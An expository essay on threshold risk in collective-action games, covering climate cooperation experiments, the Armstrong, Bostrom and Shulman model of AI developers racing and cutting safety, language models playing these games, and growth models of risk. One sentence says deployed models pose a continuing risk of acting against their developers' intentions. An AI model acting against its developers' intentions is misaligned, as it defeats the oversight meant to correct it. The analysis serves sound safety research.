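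The claim that uncertainty about the loss hardly matters also depends on players caring only about average outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of a catastrophe does not fall fast enough as its size increases, a strongly risk-averse society should put no limit on what it spends to reduce the danger. Barrett accepts that under Weitzman's assumptions each country would act whatever the others did, so coordination would be unnecessary. But he rejects the assumption behind this result, that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

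### Gradual and threshold harm compared

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the comparison with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten in each treatment. One treatment had no threshold, one had a known threshold of 150 chips, and one had a threshold between 100 and 200 chips that a computerized spinning wheel picked at the end of the game. The instructions didn't mention the climate. Players went through five practice rounds in changing groups and then played once for real. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding.

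A second experiment used the same game to look for the dividing line, with 500 students and five treatments. The two samples cannot be added together because both papers reuse the 150 and 100–200 treatments from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). Counting the shared treatments once gives 600 students in 60 groups. The table shows all six treatments, with the value of an additional costly chip to its buyer inside the range.

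| Threshold | Value of a costly chip | Predicted total | Mean total | Lowest and highest | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.05 | 0 | 49 | 22, 75 | Not possible |
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 150 or 0 | 151 | 136, 159 | Avoided by 8 of 10 groups |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 155 or 0 | 154 | 148, 160 | Ruled out by 4 groups; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance of avoiding it |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 | 117 | 80, 139 | Certain for all 10 |
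| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 | 113 | 68, 130 | Certain for all 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 | 77 | 55, 107 | Certain for 9, 93% likely for 1 |

The theory predicts that groups will buy no chips in either prisoners' dilemma, but they bought 49 on average without a threshold and 77 with an uncertain threshold between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg had expected this difference because more was at stake with the uncertain threshold, where full cooperation was worth €14 to each player rather than €4. A quarter of the players facing the uncertain threshold bought at least some costly chips, but hardly anyone did without a threshold.

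The additional chips barely reduced the risk. The risk starts to fall only at 100 chips, and just one of the ten groups got beyond that, reaching 107 and lowering its risk from 100 to 93 percent. That group is sometimes counted as a success, which overstates its result. Groups with the uncertain threshold contributed 39 percent of the jointly best number of chips, compared with 49 percent for groups without a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that warnings of "dangerous" climate change have probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more, though not by enough to avoid the danger.

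Players also used their pledges differently. With the known threshold, 71 percent said they pledged mainly to announce what they would really do or to build trust, and 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With the 100–200 range, 66 percent said they pledged mainly to get others to contribute, and only 18 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both groups were students from the same pool, and about as many in each said they generally trust other people.

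### Where behaviour broke

In the second experiment, behaviour changed between the 145–155 range and the 140–160 range, whose widths of 10 and 20 lie on either side of the predicted dividing line of 15.8. Players in both treatments pledged 15.1 chips on average, then bought 15.4 in the narrower range and 11.7 in the wider one. The share who kept their pledges fell from 80 to 55 percent, and the share who afterwards felt strongly betrayed rose from 14 to 30 percent. In the 100–200 range only 16 percent felt that way, presumably because few players had expected better.

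The success of the 145–155 groups is more impressive than it looks. With a known threshold of 150, the fair share is obviously 15 chips each. But 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten people, so some had to buy 16 while others bought 15, and they had only one round of proposals and pledges to settle who would buy more.

Behaviour changed less than outcomes did, though. Mean purchases fell by about a quarter between the two ranges, while the result went from frequent success to certain catastrophe. The best of the 140–160 groups bought 139 chips, two short of the 141 it needed to lower its risk at all. Purchases kept falling as the range widened further, from 117 to 113 to 77, although the model predicts zero for all three ranges. People seem to respond to both the dividing line and the amount of uncertainty.

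The match with 15.8 is also a limited test of the formula, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the width of the range. They found that behaviour changes somewhere between widths of 10 and 20, but did not test whether the line moves with the loss or the cost of a chip, as it should under the formula. Doubling the loss to €30, for example, should move the line to 31.6 and make even the 135–165 range safe for groups that can coordinate.

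Each treatment had only ten groups, and each group counts as one observation because players who have seen each other's pledges do not decide independently. Even if the true success rate were 26 percent, all ten groups would fail about one time in 20. Eight groups were fully safe when the threshold was known, compared with four when it was in the 145–155 range. This difference is not statistically significant, but with so few groups, that doesn't mean the two treatments are equally safe.

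### Contributions that theory does not predict

The model is most clearly wrong in predicting that players will contribute nothing. They contributed partly because the cheap chips cost so little. A player who buys all ten spends €1 and gets €0.50 back, so it costs only 50 cents to feel helpful. In the 100–200 range, 66 percent of players bought either none or exactly ten, and a third described their choice as a compromise or said that the chips were cheap. Prisoners' dilemma experiments usually find contributions between the selfish and the cooperative level. In this one, contributing was unusually cheap and the wide-range groups still failed, which if anything strengthens the pessimistic result.

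Two of the ten groups with a known threshold missed it despite the pledges, and did worse than they would have in the safe equilibrium. One of them bought 136 chips, most of the number it needed, and still lost the €15 per player.

Risk aversion explains little about how much players contributed. Between 56 and 71 percent of the players in each treatment preferred a certain €20 to an even chance of keeping €40, yet neither they nor their groups contributed noticeably more or less than others. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed games with any risk curve that falls as contributions rise. They found that the shape of the curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible, and that players can reach an equilibrium without calculating it, by copying whoever does well.

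### Ten rounds instead of one

Governments negotiate for decades and can watch what others do, which a game played once leaves out. The standard repeated version is the collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 and Barrett used for his example of the six-player treaty. Each player has €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, the players lose the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent. Most groups fell short, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 percent version with the same rules.

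Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. At 10 percent, players in a group that pays nothing can expect to keep €36 each, while those in a group that reaches the target keep €20, so they are better off ignoring the danger. At 50 percent, both plans are worth €20. Only at 90 percent, where paying nothing leaves an expected €4, was the catastrophe clearly worth avoiding, and half of the groups still failed to avoid it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) points out that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which means they contributed money but remained exposed to the risk.

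Barrett attributes the poor results in Milinski's experiment to the fact that players could not communicate or sign a treaty, although a game with two equilibria gives people good reason to talk. Later experiments support his explanation. Letting players announce their intentions improved the results considerably, and so did letting them share their mood and expectations in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. In that study, communication helped willing players to keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

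Repetition also makes it possible to test early-warning signals. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and climate scientists hope to use this slowing to locate a threshold before anyone crosses it. If such signals reduced uncertainty about the threshold enough, the prisoners' dilemma would become a coordination game partway through.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 people in Western Australia. The experiment used Milinski's rules with dollar amounts, added proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and took 90 percent of the remaining money from groups that fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round 6,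 some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for groups that stayed uncertain. The vaguer warning did not help, and groups that received it had a 38 percent chance. After the precise warning, contributions rose sharply and the chance was 61 percent, but only the rise in contributions was statistically significant.

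Hurlstone and colleagues take the 42 percent as a sign that threshold uncertainty does less harm in repeated games than in a single round, where groups facing a 100–200 chip range had almost no chance. Repetition may have helped, but so did the range of possible thresholds. When the threshold may lie anywhere from $0 up, the first dollar already lowers the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the chip game don't lower it at all.

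Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost just $22 per person. Hurlstone and colleagues find it worrying that people ignored the precautionary principle, but self-interest is enough to explain the result. In their own model, players who each do what is best for themselves contribute about $125 in total and accept a 30 percent risk, and these groups contributed $124. The model is much less accurate for the groups that received no warning, which contributed $101 when it predicted $11.

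Based on the two sets of experiments, Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold value before people act. These percentages are unlikely to carry over to real dangers. The precise warning left a range equal to 20 percent of the threshold, and it raised contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg's 140–160 range was narrower, at 13 percent of the threshold, yet every group failed. In the theory, the critical width depends on the size of the loss and the cost of effort, so a percentage that works in one game need not work in another.

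Most of this evidence comes from universities, but *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a fishing game played by 256 Colombian fishers. On average, fishers facing a threshold continued to cooperate, earning what they could without ruining the group's future catch. People who live from a shared resource may well be better at this than students who meet for an hour. However, the fishers were managing a stock over time, while players in the chip experiments had to raise a fixed sum, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

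Unlike players in the laboratory, real negotiators also don't know the range of possible thresholds or how likely each value is. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies found groups do better when they know the probabilities, while others found no significant difference.

### Language models in the same game

People have started to let AI agents negotiate over shared resources for them, which raises the question of whether the agents respond to risk as people do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game. In some games, six copies of the same model played together, at 11 levels of risk from zero to certainty. In others, a model played alongside scripted players or a second model. The researchers chose models that companies might run in large numbers, such as Claude Haiku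 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rather than the most capable ones.

In groups of identical copies, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero (the amounts match those in Milinski's game, which used euros). They did so even at a 10 percent risk, which was not worth preventing and at which all the human groups had fallen short of the target. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not benefit anyone. Grok 4.20 contributed too much at every risk level and continued after its groups had reached the target.

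Several models could identify which plan had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but their contributions hardly depended on which plan it was. The wording of the task had a larger effect. Most models contributed much less at zero risk when the instructions stated that only the player's own final payoff counted. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

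The games with these models also showed that an exact threshold leaves little room for error. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. Groups of six Gemini models always reached it, but when a Qwen model replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that habitually paid more than their share could still reach the target despite the same defection. In Barrett's equilibrium, players contribute exactly what the threshold requires, so a real agreement would probably need a safety margin that would be wasteful in the theory.

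High success rates in such groups are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents understand the danger. Anyone who used these models as stand-ins for governments would conclude that a known threshold is easy to respect at any level of risk, which is not true for people.

### Enforcement when the threshold does not deter

Early warnings are a doubtful basis for a treaty. They can miss a real threshold or signal one that does not exist. They also appear only near the tipping point, when cuts may be very expensive or too late. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries have to build a deterrent into the treaty. In their comparison of gradual and dangerous climate change, they advise negotiators to focus less on agreeing on a collective target and more on enforcing it.

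In the chip game, the penalty a treaty needs depends on how uncertain the threshold is. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a costly chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.80, so a fine of slightly more than €0.20 for each missing chip restores the safe equilibrium. If the range is 100 to 200, the fine has to exceed €0.80. Better science is therefore valuable even if it never narrows the range as far as the dividing line, because it reduces the penalty needed. The smaller fine still leaves a dangerous equilibrium in place. It makes the cheap chips worth buying, but they bring the group only to 100, and a costly chip bought below 140 returns far less than it costs. Players would therefore also have to coordinate, though pledges can help them do that in a coordination game. The larger fine removes the dangerous equilibrium because the 100 cheap chips bring the group to the bottom of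 the wider range, where the fine makes every costly chip worth buying.

Barrett and Dannenberg's model for such a treaty is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the controlled substances between countries that have joined and countries that have not. The more countries join, the more markets an outsider loses, until joining is the better choice. Protecting the ozone layer would ordinarily be a prisoners' dilemma, but the trade restrictions made it a coordination game. The Kyoto Protocol had nothing comparable. The United States never took part, and Canada had no incentive to comply or to stay. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions. Barrett also mentions technology standards, because a standard becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it.

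The laboratory evidence for this advice is indirect. Groups failed when the threshold was too uncertain, but none of them could fine or exclude anyone, so the experiments did not test whether penalties would have prevented failure. Penalties must also be credible, but trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett himself describes the credible means of enforcing this kind of cooperation as generally weak. His tongue-in-cheek way around this problem is a doomsday machine programmed to set off a catastrophe as soon as greenhouse gases reach a specified level, so that every country would know exactly where the threshold was.

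## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to build AI

In the climate games, players pay to avoid a disaster, and nobody gains by being first. AI developers also compete for a prize, and time spent on safety may lose them the lead. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this conflict in a 2013 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Their risk curve is a straight line, and the model is simple enough that we can replace the line with a threshold and calculate what changes.

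### The model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, which represents its skill and resources, is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

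A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of *m* determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If *m* is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team that drops every precaution adds only one point to its score. If *m* is 0.1, a team is certain to win if its safety level is 0.1 below everyone else's.

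### Why every team cuts corners

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. All the teams then face the same decision, so we can look for an equilibrium where they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

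If one team reduces its safety level by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The probability that the top two of *n* capabilities are within ε of each other is about *n*ε/*m*, and the team is the runner-up in 1/*n* of those cases. Its chance of winning therefore rises by about ε/*m*, however many rivals it has.

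Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*es*/*m*. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

es/m = 1/n, so s = m/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams racing to build AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The variable *m* is the importance of capability, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. The variable *e* is how much each team minds another team winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, every team chooses complete safety if *m*/(*en*) is above 1. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*en*). With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50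 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If five teams have all chosen a safety level of 0.5, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.005 in expected payoff from its better chance of winning and loses 0.002 from the added danger. Every team has the same incentive, so they all keep cutting until they reach 0.2, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.04. If all five had stayed at complete safety, each would have had the same one-in-five chance of winning but an expected payoff of 0.2. This is a prisoners' dilemma in which cutting safety corresponds to not contributing to a public good.

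### Teams, enmity and information

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, and with five, only a fifth of the time, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms divide resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk that the first artificial general intelligence is disastrous.

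Lower enmity always reduces the risk, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Merging projects also reduces the number of teams.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they can win only if all the others are weak too. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win by lowering its own to *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of *s* − Δ, or accept defeat and get (1 − *e*)*s*. It accepts defeat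 if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. A leader with a close rival therefore chooses a low safety level, however capable it is.

The table gives the risk of disaster at *m* = 1, from the report's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
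| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every column when teams know no one's capability, including their own. At *m* = 1, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, except at full enmity, where the two tie. When capability matters more, it is safer for teams to know only their own. With two teams, full enmity and *m* = 4, the risk is 8 percent if teams know only their own capability and 23 percent if they know both. In the first case, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. As *m* grows, this becomes unlikely faster than the close contest that creates the danger when both capabilities are known.

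For the same reason, extra teams can occasionally make a secretive race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and *m* = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak. At *m* = 3, the risk is still twice as high with five teams as with two.

These results are a poor basis for a policy of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach agreements, and their model does not include agreements. When they published the model in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added to the abstract that its lessons depend on the results holding in more realistic models.

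### The same race with a threshold

The following variation, which is not in the paper, changes only the risk curve. The winner's AI is certain to work if its safety level is at least 0.6, and certain to cause a disaster if it is lower. All the teams know this.

A team that cuts its safety level to 0.59 is more likely to win, but a win is now worth nothing to it. It would do at least as well by staying at 0.6, whatever its rivals do. Going above 0.6 lowers its chance of winning without making its AI any safer. So although the teams compete as hard as before, they no longer race to the bottom. Each chooses exactly 0.6, and the risk is zero with any number of teams and any level of enmity.

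Unlike the two developers facing a known threshold, a team in the race doesn't need its rivals' help to be safe. If its rivals are all reckless, a careful team still wins whenever its capability is far enough ahead of theirs, and it gets nothing otherwise. Recklessness can persist only if the threshold is so high relative to *m* that a careful team could never beat reckless ones.

Now suppose that the teams don't know where the threshold is, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between *a* and *a* + *w*. Inside that range, a safety level of *s* is enough with probability (*s* − *a*)/*w*. As in the game without a prize, uncertainty turns the jump into a slope. If no team knows anyone's capability, the earlier steps give

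e(s − a)/(wm) = 1/(wn), so s = a + m/(en)

Raising the safety level above *a* + *w*, the top of the range, has no benefit. Below that level, the risk is 1 − *m*/(*enw*). The risk is zero when *w* is at most *m*/(*en*).

The teams choose a safety level *m*/(*en*) above the lowest possible threshold, *a*, whatever the width of the range, *w*. The width determines how much of the danger that distance removes. With five teams and *m* = *e* = 1, the distance is 0.2. If *w* = 1, it covers a fifth of the range and the risk is 80 percent. At *w* = 0.5 the risk is 60 percent, and at *w* = 0.2 it is zero. The position of the range doesn't affect the risk as long as complete safety reaches its top, because every team has to go at least as far as *a* and so none loses the lead by doing so.

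When *a* = 0 and *w* = 1, the threshold may lie anywhere between no precautions and complete safety, and the probability that *s* is enough is *s*. This is the risk curve in the 2013 report, so the original model also describes a threshold about which the teams know nothing.

The dividing line in the race is *m*/(*en*), which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five, whereas in the climate model it did not depend on the number of countries. Merging teams can therefore substitute for better knowledge of the threshold. If the range is 0.5 wide, reducing five teams to two cuts the risk from 60 percent to zero. Research that narrows the range also lowers the risk, even if the range stays wider than the dividing line.

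The result is weaker if teams know their capabilities. Only safety levels within the range matter, so halving the range's width, *w*, halves what a team can usefully gain by being careless. This has the same effect as doubling *m*, so we can reuse the report's other formulas with *m*/*w* in place of *m*. The next table applies this substitution for five teams with *m* = *e* = 1.

| Width of the range | Teams know no capabilities | Only their own | Everyone's |
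|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original model) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0 (known threshold) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If everyone knows who is ahead, even a range of 0.1 leaves a 22 percent risk, because the two leading teams are sometimes almost level and will then give up safety for a tiny advantage. Only an exact threshold removes the risk completely. Learning who is ahead can therefore undo much of the safety gained by learning where the threshold lies.

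### What the result rests on

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster wipes out the winner's gain along with everyone else's. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the disaster need not be extinction, since a lesser accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with nothing.

The threshold result depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. Suppose instead that the winner keeps a share *v* of the prize after a disaster. If anything short of complete safety causes a disaster and *m* = *e* = 1, a team that drops all its precautions is sure to beat careful rivals and receives *v*. If it stays careful, it wins the full prize with probability 1/*n*. With five teams, the safe equilibrium therefore breaks down once a reckless winner can keep more than a fifth of the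 prize. A company may be in that position if it expects to get rich before the damage appears, or expects most of the damage to fall on others.

The model also counts only the winner's safety level, though a team that loses may have run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to two states racing to build a military technology, and let the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety. Each state then invests less, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If winner and loser count equally, the 50 percent risk for two teams with *m* = *e* = 1 rises to 75 percent. A threshold would bring back the coordination problem. If two teams needed an average safety level of 0.8 to prevent a disaster, a team with a reckless rival could not prevent one by itself, so recklessness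 by both would again be an equilibrium.

The third assumption is that one team takes the whole prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The promise reduces the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity. If two teams with *m* = *e* = 1 each pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. If neither team knows any capabilities, the risk then falls from 50 to 20 percent. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, which makes it an assurance contract. A winner powerful enough to obstruct the courts might still break its promise.

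The race happens in a single move, so teams cannot respond to one another as they can in races that unfold over time, such as the one Fudenberg and Koh analyse.

### How decisive a small lead is

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Research also involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it through a quantity they call decisiveness. If we write it as *d*, a state whose score is ahead by *L* wins with probability

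1/(1 + exp(−dL))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *d* is 1, 65 percent if *d* is 6 and 88 percent if *d* is 20. As *d* grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the original.

The race is safer when decisiveness, *d*, is low. The result is then mostly luck, so giving up safety hardly improves a state's chances, and close to *d* = 0 neither state takes any risk. If states know no one's capabilities, or only their own, the risk rises steadily with *d*. If they know each other's, it rises sharply at first and then falls slightly once *d* is above about 20.

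Whether secrecy is safer also depends on decisiveness (*d*). With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, sharing information about capabilities is safer than keeping it private when *d* is below 6, and more dangerous when *d* is above 6. Openness lets a state that is far behind see that cutting corners is pointless. It also lets two evenly matched states see that they are evenly matched, which is dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to win the race. With these values, the difference fades when *d* is extremely large, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent either way. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about shared information therefore applies only to some close, predictable races.

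Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States was spending far more on building one and treating it as far more urgent. The example fits the theory, but decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain people sounded, and fear of Germany could also explain the increase in American effort.

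Luck would matter much less in the threshold variation. If the teams knew the safety threshold, a win below it would be worthless, whether it came from skill, carelessness or chance.

### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race with a linear risk curve. Their game builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. They paired participants recruited online and told each pair that they represented two companies competing for technological supremacy.

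In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

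The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Players who finished behind faced no setback and kept what they had earned in each round.

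Raising the maximum risk changed behaviour very little. The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. The players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they raced.

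At a maximum risk of 90 percent, this behaviour greatly reduced expected scores. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if they always chose Safe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can expect about 99 points by choosing Unsafe in one of the nine rounds, which puts them half a step ahead and wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can use such strategies. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only stable one at 90 percent is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

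The small drop from 64 to 56 percent is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the other results and ran it months later. In that group, 69 percent of the players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The drop is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics.

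The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses behind any of these patterns in advance, and they caution against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

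The experiment also differs from the 2013 model because a setback hit only the winner, so players could not harm their rivals by being careless, as AI developers could. Many players cut corners even though they alone bore the risk. Because the risk rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe rounds, we cannot infer from the results whether a known threshold would have stopped them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race in groups of two to five. The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe equally often overall but reacted differently to risk and to their rivals. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to what one would expect from the 2013 model, but this is weak evidence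 about the theory because the players often misunderstood the game.

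## Growth models: risk that persists and thresholds crossed once

In a race, each developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Growth economists usually model a single decision-maker instead, a "social planner" who chooses how fast a whole society advances and how much it spends on safety. Nobody can free ride, but the shape of the risk curve still determines whether the danger ends when society stops advancing.

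### When standing still is safe

Suppose that a technology's capability runs from 0 to 100, and that a catastrophe happens as soon as society crosses a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. Society has reached 40 without harm, so the threshold must lie between 40 and 100, and advancing to 50 crosses it with probability 10/60, or about 17 percent. If no catastrophe happens, society can stay at 50 indefinitely without further risk.

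Now suppose there is no such threshold, but a society at 50 faces a hazard rate of 2 percent a year. The probability of catastrophe is 18 percent over ten years, almost the same as for the single step. It rises to 63 percent after 50 years and 86 percent after a century. Stopping at 50 does not help, because the society faces the hazard for as long as it stays there.

Speed matters only when the hazard is continuing. With a threshold, ten small steps from 40 to 50 carry the same 17 percent risk as one jump. Going back from 50 to 40 achieves nothing against a threshold that society has not yet reached, but it does reduce a continuing hazard if the hazard at 40 is lower.

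The continuing hazard also needs a larger reward than the 17 percent step to be worth accepting. If society cares only about average income and 40 is free of risk, the step is worth taking when it raises income by at least 20 percent. As Growiec and Prettner point out, a constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, the rate at which people value the future less than the present. If that rate is 3 percent, adding 2 points for the hazard removes two fifths of the value of all future income, so income would have to rise by 67 percent. The two dangers would be equally bad at a discount rate of 10 percent, and the continuing hazard is worse for societies more patient than that.

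This kind of analysis began in environmental economics. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists Tsur and Zemel (1996) among the economists who modelled catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock the planner controls, such as greenhouse gases. Lemoine and Traeger have studied climate tipping points.

Standing still is safe only if the damage appears as soon as society crosses the threshold. But damage can be delayed, as with an ice sheet that may take centuries to melt. If society has just moved from 30 to 40 and the damage takes decades to show, there is a 10/70, or 14 percent, chance that it has already crossed the threshold, in which case stopping now would be too late.

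### State risk and step risk

The hazard of 2 percent a year is a state risk, which accumulates over time. The unknown threshold creates a step risk, which arises only when there is an advance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI. A deployed model poses a state risk because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model with unknown properties poses a step risk, which depends on how far the frontier moves.

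Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the distinction to argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. (They call step risk "transition risk".) In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The time that society spends at each level is the inverse of its speed, so the total hazard is

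H = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total hazard. A dangerous period lasting 50 years, with a 2 percent risk each year, carries a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. If society passes through the same levels in 25 years, the probability is 39 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in an earlier version of the model, where growth brings larger annual risks but fewer years of them.

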